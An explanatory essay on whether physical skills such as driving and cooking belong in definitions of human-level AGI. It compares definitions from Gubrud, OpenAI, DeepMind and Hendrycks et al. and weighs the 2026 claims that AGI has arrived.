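# Whether an AI system that cannot drive a car or cook a meal counts as human-level AGI

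## What does "human-level AGI" mean, and why are driving and cooking used to test it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Researchers, companies and journalists disagree about which tasks to include and which humans to compare the system with, and adding "human-level" doesn't resolve either disagreement. Some include everything a competent adult can do, such as driving and cooking, while others count only mental tasks, so a system that has never moved an object could meet their definition.

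"General" describes how many kinds of task a system can attempt, not how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. By contrast, the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were barely articulate, but people could ask them for almost anything.

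That breadth came from a narrow exercise, in which developers train a large language model to predict the next word in a passage of text. To do this well on a recipe, the model needs to learn grammar, and also that the onions usually go into the pan before the stock. Training on enough text therefore gives it a good deal of knowledge about the world, which people can use for tasks nobody trained it to do. A model that people can use for many kinds of task in this way is called general-purpose, whereas engineers build a specialised system for a single kind, such as driving.

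Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this sort of generality was enough and that AGI arrived with the early language models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term before companies did, says even today's models should not be called general. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while reading less, whereas current models are trained on most of the internet.

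It also matters whether a task is cognitive or physical. A person can complete a cognitive task, such as translating a contract or finding an error in a spreadsheet, by perceiving, reasoning and communicating, without moving objects. A physical task requires moving a body, a vehicle or objects. Driving and cooking are physical tasks, but a large part of each is cognitive. A driver has to guess whether a child on the kerb is about to step out. A cook has to work out when to start the rice so that it is ready with the fish, and what to do if there is no rice. Failure at either task can therefore come from poor thinking or poor physical control, and an observer cannot always tell which.

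### How the car and the kitchen became tests

Predictions about AI have listed manual chores beside intellectual ones since at least 1970. That year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." His list illustrates breadth more than it defines a test, because it has no procedure or pass mark. A machine that could do everything on it would have roughly the range of an ordinary adult. Minsky put greasing a car next to reading Shakespeare without suggesting that the two belong to different fields of research.

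In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed an employment test, under which a machine reaches human level when it can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Those jobs include driving lorries and cooking in restaurants as well as accounting, so no machine could pass in full by thinking alone. The test also allows partial credit, because occupations can be counted. A machine that did all the office work and none of the manual work would get a fairly informative partial score. A full pass would show that machines can replace human labour across the economy. But unless the test requires a single system, a thousand specialised machines could pass it between them, so the result would show less about any one machine.

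The coffee test, which Scientific American describes as "often attributed" to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is much smaller. A machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Vending machines already make coffee, so the difficulty lies in the unfamiliar home, where the machine has to find the kitchen, recognise the household's coffee maker, search the cupboards for coffee and filters, and work controls it has not seen before. Success would be good evidence of practical competence, meaning the ability to finish ordinary real-world tasks reliably in unfamiliar surroundings. It would be weaker evidence of generality, because a robot trained to make coffee in ten thousand kitchens could pass the test and still be unable to fry an egg.

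Cooking proper came in with a bet. In the spring of 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's forecasts, answered with an open letter. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, first said what he took the term to mean: an intelligence that can turn to many kinds of problem and is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He then offered Musk $100,000 on five predictions, which he had adapted from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In 2029, Marcus wrote, AI would not be able to:

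- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and turn them into a form that a computer can check.

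Marcus ordered these tasks from those easiest for most people to those that need real expertise, with cooking in the middle. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. In 2024 Marcus added that one system must do all three, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The reasoning is that no single task shows generality, but one system doing several different tasks comes closer.

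People who cite the cooking challenge often leave out that a system does not have to pass all five tasks. Four of them need no body, so a system could win the bet for Musk without cooking. Marcus would accept cooking as one piece of evidence for AGI, but he did not make it a requirement.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported a few days later, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, that other backers had raised the stake fivefold and that Musk had not replied. They said the cooking task came from Wozniak's coffee test. They also named driving as an everyday task that AI still did less well than people, "especially in unexpected circumstances".

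Those last words give the reason for using such tasks, which Marcus had explained in the letter. Training data is plentiful for common situations, and current techniques handle them well, which makes a system look better than it is. There is very little data for rare situations. A person who comes across a strange object can reason about what it might be and how it got there, while a system that depends on having seen many similar cases may go badly wrong. His example was a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport when its owner summoned it by remote control.

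Marcus thought that a household robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car, because road layouts are similar from one town to the next, while every home is different and has its own dangers. He was writing about 2022 systems. How far his argument still holds depends on how well later systems handle rare cases, which has to be measured.

### From "any task" to work at a computer

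Accounts of the term's age differ. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates it to the middle of the twentieth century, whereas Marcus credits its current use to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The term became popular around the turn of the century. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers adopted it in reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They thought their colleagues were perfecting single skills and had lost sight of the original aim of building a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a way of dismissing everyone else's work as narrow.

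According to Science News, AGI originally meant a computer that could perform any task a human could, such as making coffee or fixing a car. Robotics then fell behind the rest of computing, and most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person can do at a computer. More recently, some have narrowed it further, to most of the "economically valuable" tasks among those. OpenAI's charter uses similar wording, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but that phrase does not itself exclude manual work.

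Mitchell describes the same sequence. She told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world because it had become clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. This difficulty is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what people find easy, such as folding laundry or turning a doorknob, is hard for machines, and vice versa.

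If Mitchell is right, people changed the definition because one part of the goal had proved difficult. The newer definition could still be sound, since there may be good independent reasons to exclude physical skills. But the change means that a forecast of human-level AI from 1970 or 2005 and an announcement from 2026 may refer to quite different achievements, even though they use nearly the same name.

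Current usage mostly ties AGI to intellectual tasks. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’* describes AGI as matching or exceeding humans at "intellectual tasks" and mentions no others. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast episode from the spring of 2026, quotes Brockman as predicting that AGI would soon cover almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer". Even Marcus has moved some way in this direction. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, later drew up a list of ten tasks, from which Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, picks out writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. None of these requires the ability to cook.

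### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can operate a computer much as a person does, through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In OpenAI's demonstrations, which suggest the kind of work he had in mind, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says the model can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. All of these tasks are done at a computer.

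Brockman hedged the claim. He told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or close (Information Age).

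Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the company put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and expects to sell many more chips for such models. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the basis for Huang's claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

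The complaint is fair, and it applies to Brockman too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, found that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's own definition, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. That definition differs from the charter wording that Business Standard quotes, and it names no tasks. Asked the question directly in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "almost this blurry thing". He expected a model from around this time, perhaps the one before or after Astra, to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

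In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg notes that his September post did not mention this definition. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that Astra building such a company remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen. Astra has very high scores on several cognitive tests, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind one of the most prominent, said it was not claiming AGI based on them.

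### Two questions inside one objection

Someone might answer Huang that Astra cannot cook dinner. This could be an objection about what "AGI" means. If the term means a machine with the full range of a competent adult's abilities, then it includes cooking, and Astra is not AGI however well it reasons. No experiment can settle what the term should cover, and the relevant arguments are about what people need it for.

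The same remark could also be an objection to the system's thinking. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen takes planning, attention and quick recovery from surprises, and a system that cannot do it may lack some of these. Whether this objection holds depends largely on why the system fails. Leaving oil on the heat while looking for the salt is a planning failure that better hands would not fix, whereas a gripper too stiff to hold an egg is a hardware fault.

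Weak results can raise this second question even on tasks that require no physical action. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". This is one anecdote about an older model and proves little, but limits in robotics can't explain the difficulty. A similar argument holds that if machines could think as well as people, their effect on the whole economy should be larger than the one we see.

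Whether AGI must be able to cook is a separate question from whether poor results at ordinary work suggest that a system's cognition falls short. Someone can answer no to the first and yes to the second. Someone who requires cooking would not call a machine AGI if it couldn't cook, even if it thought as well as any human.

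## Which definitions of AGI require physical skill, and why do the others leave it out?

Few of the well-known definitions of AGI clearly require physical skill. Most cover only cognitive tasks. OpenAI's, one of the most quoted, refers to "most economically valuable work", so whether it requires physical skill depends on what "most" means. Some people leave physical skill out because they want to measure cognitive ability on its own, while others mainly point out that robots lag behind software.

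### The earliest definitions

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and he wanted AI that was useful in practice. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compares nine definitions and quotes him as asking for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

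Gubrud's definition leans towards physical work, since industrial operations include repairing pumps and loading lorries, but it leaves open whether the system must handle the objects itself. He wrote of work that needs a human intelligence and did not mention a human body. A system that told a mechanic through a headset which valve to close might be usable in that phase of the work without touching the valve.

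According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg came up with the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, which describes AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. That description neither mentions nor excludes physical tasks. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Goertzel later limited the definition to cognitive tasks, describing AGI as a machine that can do the ones people can typically do.

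Morris and colleagues cite a 2008 work by Legg for the definition limited to cognitive tasks, so at least one of the people who named the field had probably settled on it long before chatbots made AGI without physical skills look attainable. This complicates the account from Science News and Melanie Mitchell, in which researchers narrowed AGI after disappointing results in robotics, though common usage may well have changed in that way.

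In 2015, Murray Shanahan defined AGI as an unspecialised AI that could learn "as broad a range of tasks" as a person can. He didn't limit the tasks to cognitive ones, so cooking could count. But the AI's tasks need not be the same as a person's, so a system that can't cook might still qualify by doing many things that no person can.

### OpenAI's charter and the value of work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that work largely without supervision and outperform people at "most economically valuable work". It doesn't exclude manual work, so on a plain reading, jobs such as plumbing and lorry driving count towards the total. But because the
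 definition only requires "most" of this work, a system could meet it without doing any manual jobs, provided that other work makes up more than half of the total.

Morris and colleagues thought that OpenAI probably didn't mean to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is fairly weak evidence, since a decision about research priorities doesn't show what OpenAI meant when it wrote its charter three years earlier, and a company can reopen a division without changing its charter.

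The economic standard also treats the same activity differently depending on whether anyone pays for it. A restaurant cook is paid to make dinner, but a parent who makes the same dinner at home is not, so the charter may not count the parent's work at all. Morris and colleagues object that an economic measure can miss parts of intelligence such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, add that the definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. That assumption gives anyone who uses cooking as a test of everyday human ability a reason to be wary of the definition.

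OpenAI published new principles in 2026, which place less weight on AGI than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions possible collaboration with "other AGI efforts".

### The "Levels of AGI" scale

Morris and colleagues grade AI on a scale instead of setting a single threshold, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by level of automation. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do at that standard). An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

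A system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. To qualify for a level, the system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best matched what many people mean by AGI.

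Physical tasks are not part of the scale. Its "general" column covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including the ability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. By contrast, they do treat learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help as prerequisites. (They also hold that a system can qualify by showing what it can do, without anyone deploying it.)

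Morris and colleagues justify leaving physical skill out of their definition by observing that most existing definitions focus on cognitive tasks and that physical capabilities seem to lag behind the rest. Neither is a strong argument. The first doesn't explain why the other definitions focus on cognitive tasks. The second could equally be a reason to keep physical skill in the goal, since people use it every day. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system may need a body to learn some of what it must know about the world. The body would then be a means of reaching AGI, but physical skill would still not be part of the definition.

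The scale also doesn't record the extra generality that they say physical skill brings, so two systems with equal cognitive abilities would get the same level even if only one could cook.

### A score out of 100 for the mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It leaves out motor skill and touch because it aims to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Actuators are the motors and other parts that make a machine move.

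Hendrycks and colleagues took their method from human intelligence testing. Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people many different tests and studying which results rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of that work, divides intelligence into broad abilities such as working memory and visual processing, and each of these into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten abilities worth 10% each. A system earns part of the 10% for each narrower ability it shows, and a total of 100% means AGI.

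| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

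Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning that neither could retain new information, such as a person's name from yesterday or a grocery list. Developers often work around this by giving a model a very long text to consult, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is inefficient and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

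These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025, not the systems of late 2026. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition is a collection of task descriptions with examples, so people have to do the grading, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to give somewhat different scores.

The tests behind this score involve no cooking, but they cover some of the thinking that cooking requires. One sample question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another is whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. The visual reasoning tests include choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning as a whole. Planning, which cooking also requires, is worth only 1% of the total, and GPT-5 earned that point.

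The boundary between mental and physical skill also isn't entirely clear. One of the speed tests is to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds with a physical or virtual mouse, so the score includes control of an on-screen pointer, though not the ability to stir food in a pan.

Leaving out physical skill matters most for a system that would otherwise qualify as AGI. If an evaluator added it as an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 52%, which would hardly change anyone's view of GPT-5. A system with full marks on the original ten abilities and zero on physical skill would fall from 100% to about 91%, and would no longer qualify because AGI requires 100%.

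Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their list isn't exhaustive and that other theories of intelligence include bodily skill. Gary Marcus is a co-author, and the bet he offered Elon Musk didn't require cooking either.

The same paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people do, so that human labour is no longer worth paying for. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that Replacement AI includes physical tasks, unlike AGI. They want "AGI" to describe a machine comparable to one educated person, and use other terms for machines that could take over an economy.

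### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind returned to the question in March 2026 with a new framework, and this one does include movement. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties:

- perception;
- generation, meaning the production of outputs;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking;
- executive functions such as planning;
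- problem solving;
- social cognition.

An appendix breaks the faculties down further, dividing generation into text, speech, thoughts and actions. The actions include "motor control", which Burnell and colleagues define as the ability to control a body or the moving parts of a robot. They count carrying out an action as generation, but deciding which action to take as reasoning and planning. A robot that plans to crack an egg gently but crushes it therefore has a weakness in generation.

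This contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues, who five months earlier had not counted motor skill as part of the mind. Legg co-wrote both DeepMind papers, and the earlier one also restricted AGI to non-physical tasks.

The new framework gives much less detail about the senses a cook uses, because their importance for intelligence remains unclear. Burnell and colleagues write that touch, smell and temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

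Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and calculate the share of those adults that the system beats. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system below the middle of the human range in even one of the ten faculties has a significant cognitive weakness and cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

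Whether that rule disqualifies a machine with no control of its arms depends on how evaluators combine scores within a faculty. Suppose they average four tests of generation, and a system scores 95 out of 100 on each of text, speech and computer control but zero on motor control. Its average is about 71. If the middle person in the sample averages 65, the system is above the human median for generation even though it can't pick up a cup. Burnell and colleagues don't specify a method, saying only that a simple total is possible and that more sophisticated statistics might be better.

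A fair comparison with humans would also be hard to arrange. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to do the tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. That is easy enough with a written question. But when the task is handling an egg, a person has two sensitive hands and the machine may have a gripper, so evaluators would need to decide whether the gripper is part of what they are testing.

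So far, motor control is mostly just listed as an ability. The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition to build tests for the five faculties where existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Generation, the faculty that includes motor control, was not among them, so the competition did not cover tests of movement.

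### Is leaving out the body a value judgement?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the exclusion directly. They start from the idea that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone generous, for example, describes how they give and also praises them for it. To call behaviour intelligent is likewise to say that it is good in some way, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that defining AGI requires the same decision, and that people who define it often present the decision as a technical one.

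On this view, "privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice", meaning a choice about what matters, and it is likely to affect what people build. If companies and funders treat AGI as their main goal, and AGI requires only tasks done on a computer, they will put more effort into software for office work and less into machines that could help someone at home.

Critics of "Levels of AGI" call its exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, and find it odd because physical tasks seem no harder to define and measure than mental ones. They are mostly right. Morris and colleagues mention custom and the state of robotics, but they don't explain why either should settle the definition. A cooking test is easy to specify, since people can check whether the meal is cooked. Running it is much more expensive than asking a chatbot questions, because it needs robots, kitchens and people to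 watch them. That cost is a good reason to test cognitive tasks first, but it has no bearing on what "AGI" should mean.

Still, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that including physical skill and excluding it both depend on values. Their argument therefore doesn't show that AGI ought to include it, and someone who requires cooking also has to defend that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing a year later, state their reason for leaving it out, which is that they want to measure the mind. That reason holds if controlling a hand is a physical ability rather than a mental one. Burnell and colleagues count such control as a cognitive ability, and if they are right, a measure of the mind should include it.

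### A separate name: physical AGI

Another option is to leave the meaning of "AGI" unchanged and give the more demanding goal its own name, as *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) does with "physical AGI". The term means a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that can solve unfamiliar problems in many domains about as well as a capable person. A robot that could only cook would not qualify, and neither would a system that could only produce text, however capable it was.

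The team describes such a system along four dimensions. Breadth is the range of conditions in which the system works, and depth is how well and how reliably it performs within them. These two follow the "Levels of AGI" distinction between generality and performance. Plasticity is the ability to learn when existing skills are not enough, and the team measures it by the time, practice, computation, supervision and risk that the learning involves. Continuity means that the system retains useful learning instead of starting again each time.

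The last two matter because a large set of fixed skills can look like general ability. For example, the first section's robot, trained in ten thousand kitchens, might find a drawer that won't open. The drawer may be locked or jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip, and each needs a different response. If the robot works out the cause and opens the drawer, it has adapted. Under the team's definitions, it has expanded its abilities only if it keeps what it learned and can then handle conditions in which it used to fail, without losing older skills. The team also says an evaluator should not count a task as new merely because nobody has tested the robot on it before.

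Physical AGI has no pass mark or official set of tests, so it describes a goal more than it offers a way to measure whether a system has reached it. In this debate, the term mainly lets people ask for a machine that can cook without claiming that every other use of "AGI" is mistaken.

### One system under nine definitions

A hypothetical AI system beats nine out of ten skilled adults at any task a person can do through a screen, keyboard, camera and microphone. It works for weeks without supervision and remembers what it learns. Its developers connect it to a good robot body and ask it to cook dinner. It plans the meal and notices on camera that the onions are burning, but it can't control the arms well enough to lift the pan.

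| Definition | Is this system AGI? | The clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Probably not | It must be usable in "any phase" of industrial or military operations. It might pass if directing other people's hands counts. |
| Legg and Goertzel | Yes | Only cognitive tasks count. |
| Shanahan, 2015 | Unclear | Its range of tasks must be "as broad" as a human's, but need not be the same. |
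| OpenAI, charter | Depends on the measure | It must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at Expert level | General ability means a range of "non-physical tasks". |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Yes, if it scores 100% | The standard is "cognitive versatility and proficiency", with no test of bodily movement. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Replacement AI | No | It must do "almost all tasks", including physical ones. |
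| Burnell and colleagues | Depends on the scoring | "Motor control" is part of generation, but other skills might make up for it. |
| *Physical AI*, physical AGI | No | It must act reliably in the physical world. |

The verdicts differ only because of the wording, since everyone would agree on what the system can do.

### "Most" work and "all" work

Whether the imagined system counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on what OpenAI means by "most". Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 45 work at desks and earn 60% of all wages, while the other 55 do physical work and earn 40%. A system that outperformed people at all the desk work but none of the physical work would be AGI if OpenAI counted wages but not if it counted jobs, since desk workers earn most of the wages but hold fewer than half the jobs.

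Many jobs also mix the two kinds of work. A nurse writes notes and lifts patients. Someone who counts whole jobs would say a system that can only do desk work can't do the nurse's job, while someone who counts tasks would give it credit for the notes. Counting tasks makes it easier for such a system to reach "most".

If the charter required "all" economically valuable work, a system that couldn't do physical jobs such as plumbing would fail. But that would be a strange standard for human-level ability, because no human meets it. A person who can cook, drive and keep accounts usually can't also perform surgery. A machine that could do every job would match the whole workforce, which is much closer to Replacement AI than to one competent adult.

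A standard based on one adult can produce a different result. Cooking and driving are common abilities, so a machine that can do neither lacks abilities that many people have, whatever share of wages goes to cooks and drivers. The same machine can still meet a standard that requires only "most" work, if it can do enough other work.

Counting tasks instead of wages doesn't solve the problem. "Make dinner" can be one task, or forty if someone lists every chop and stir. *Physical AI* warns that many tasks with different names rely on the same grasp, while a small change in friction can call for quite different control. Two people who agree that AGI means doing most tasks could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same machine, only because one of them listed kitchen work in more detail.

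## Does failing to drive or cook show a limit of the mind or only the lack of a body?

An AI system may be unable to cook because it has no body, because nobody has trained it to cook with the robot body it has, or because it needs far more practice than a person would, even with a body and training. We can infer almost nothing about a system's intelligence from its lack of a body, and little more from its lack of a skill that nobody has taught it. Very slow learning is much better evidence of a mental limit, though it is harder to measure than it sounds.

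### A system with no body

People can lose the use of their bodies and keep their intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, that today's large language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they answer the objection that these models have no bodies by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, so they conclude that intelligence should not require motor ability.

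A paralysed chef can't lift a pan, but she can tell a helper to take it off the heat because the butter is browning. An evaluator could test an AI system the same way, by giving it a camera and having someone who knows nothing about cooking follow its instructions exactly. If the helper does so and the meal still burns, the fault lies in the system's thinking.

Being unable to move is not evidence against intelligence, but that doesn't show that a language model would cook well if it had arms. When an accident paralyses a driver, her friends know that she still understands traffic because they have seen her drive. Whether a language model has that kind of understanding is still in dispute.

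If a system still can't drive or cook once it is connected to a robot with cameras, wheels and arms, its failure needs an explanation other than the lack of a body.

### A system that has not learned

Many adults can't drive, some because they never needed to and others because they gave up after a few lessons. Nobody could drive a car in 1800, but people still had general intelligence. A definition that requires the skill itself excludes all these people, and one that requires cooking excludes many more.

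Whether a system could learn to drive is a more sensible question than whether it can already drive. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI partly by this distinction. Some definitions require an AI that can do tasks "out of the box", while others require one that can learn to do them. They prefer the second kind because testing whether a system can do everything would require a list of tasks that never stops growing, whereas an evaluator can test its ability to learn by giving it new tasks and measuring how quickly it picks them up.

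But if we ask only for the ability to learn, developers can excuse every failure by saying that the system hasn't learned that task yet. That excuse is believable for a forty-year-old who has never driven, because most people can drive after some lessons. An AI system has no such record, so somebody has to try teaching it the task. And with unlimited time and data, a machine could probably learn almost any fixed task, so "it could learn" means little without a time limit.

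### How quickly does a teenager learn to drive?

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks that current systems fail badly when practice is limited. At a summit in India in February 2026, he granted that AI can pass the bar exam and do well in mathematics olympiads, but he said that no car can teach itself to drive "in 20 hours of practice, like a 17-year-old" (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). In a post on X on 4 July, LeCun (2026) repeated the comparison and added that no household robot can do what a ten-year-old does when first asked. He concluded, "The G in AGI is nonsense."

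The July post also complained that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. That complaint is about finished skill, and it weakens each time robotaxis start work in another city. Their spread doesn't weaken the claim about learning, because the cars took more than 20 hours to reach their current skill. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the robotaxi company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

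LeCun's explanation is that current systems lack a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", because they can't predict what their actions will do. A world model is a system that makes such predictions. If s(t) is the state of the world now and a(t) is an action the system is considering, the model estimates the next state:

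s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A system that can accurately predict the results of its actions can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. A learner driver does something similar when she slows down before a bend. She has never left the road at speed, but she can predict what would happen. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun contrasts this with a pure language model, which he says developers must train for every situation it might meet. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, which is a form of search.

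LeCun is also executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, so he stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. That is a reason to check his comparison, and the 20-hour figure in particular needs checking.

A 17-year-old taking her first driving lesson has already spent nearly 87,000 hours, at 14 waking hours a day, judging distances, moving around and guessing what other people are about to do. François Chollet, another AI researcher, allowed for this in 2019 when he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. By his definition, the 20 hours are only the last part of what it takes to produce a driver.

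Some robots now learn in a similar order, with broad practice first and a short course afterwards. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes how the company taught new household jobs, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, to a model it had already trained on many kinds of robot movement. Most of the jobs needed less than nine hours of data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The company gave the same lessons to a model that had learned from images and text but had no earlier robot training. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. The earlier practice made the short course work, as it presumably does for the teenager.

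Those nine hours still produced only one narrow skill, which worked about half the time, whereas the teenager's 20 hours let her drive down streets she had never seen. LeCun's comparison exaggerates the gap, but he is right that one exists. Neither of the earlier explanations accounts for this gap in ability, because these robots have bodies and people have tried to teach them.

It is uncertain whether a machine that is slow to learn driving is also slow to learn other tasks. It might learn driving slowly because there is little data about movement, and still learn desk work quickly. To find out, an evaluator needs unfamiliar tasks with no physical part, such as the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests may be a sign of a wider problem, since physical limitations can't explain it.

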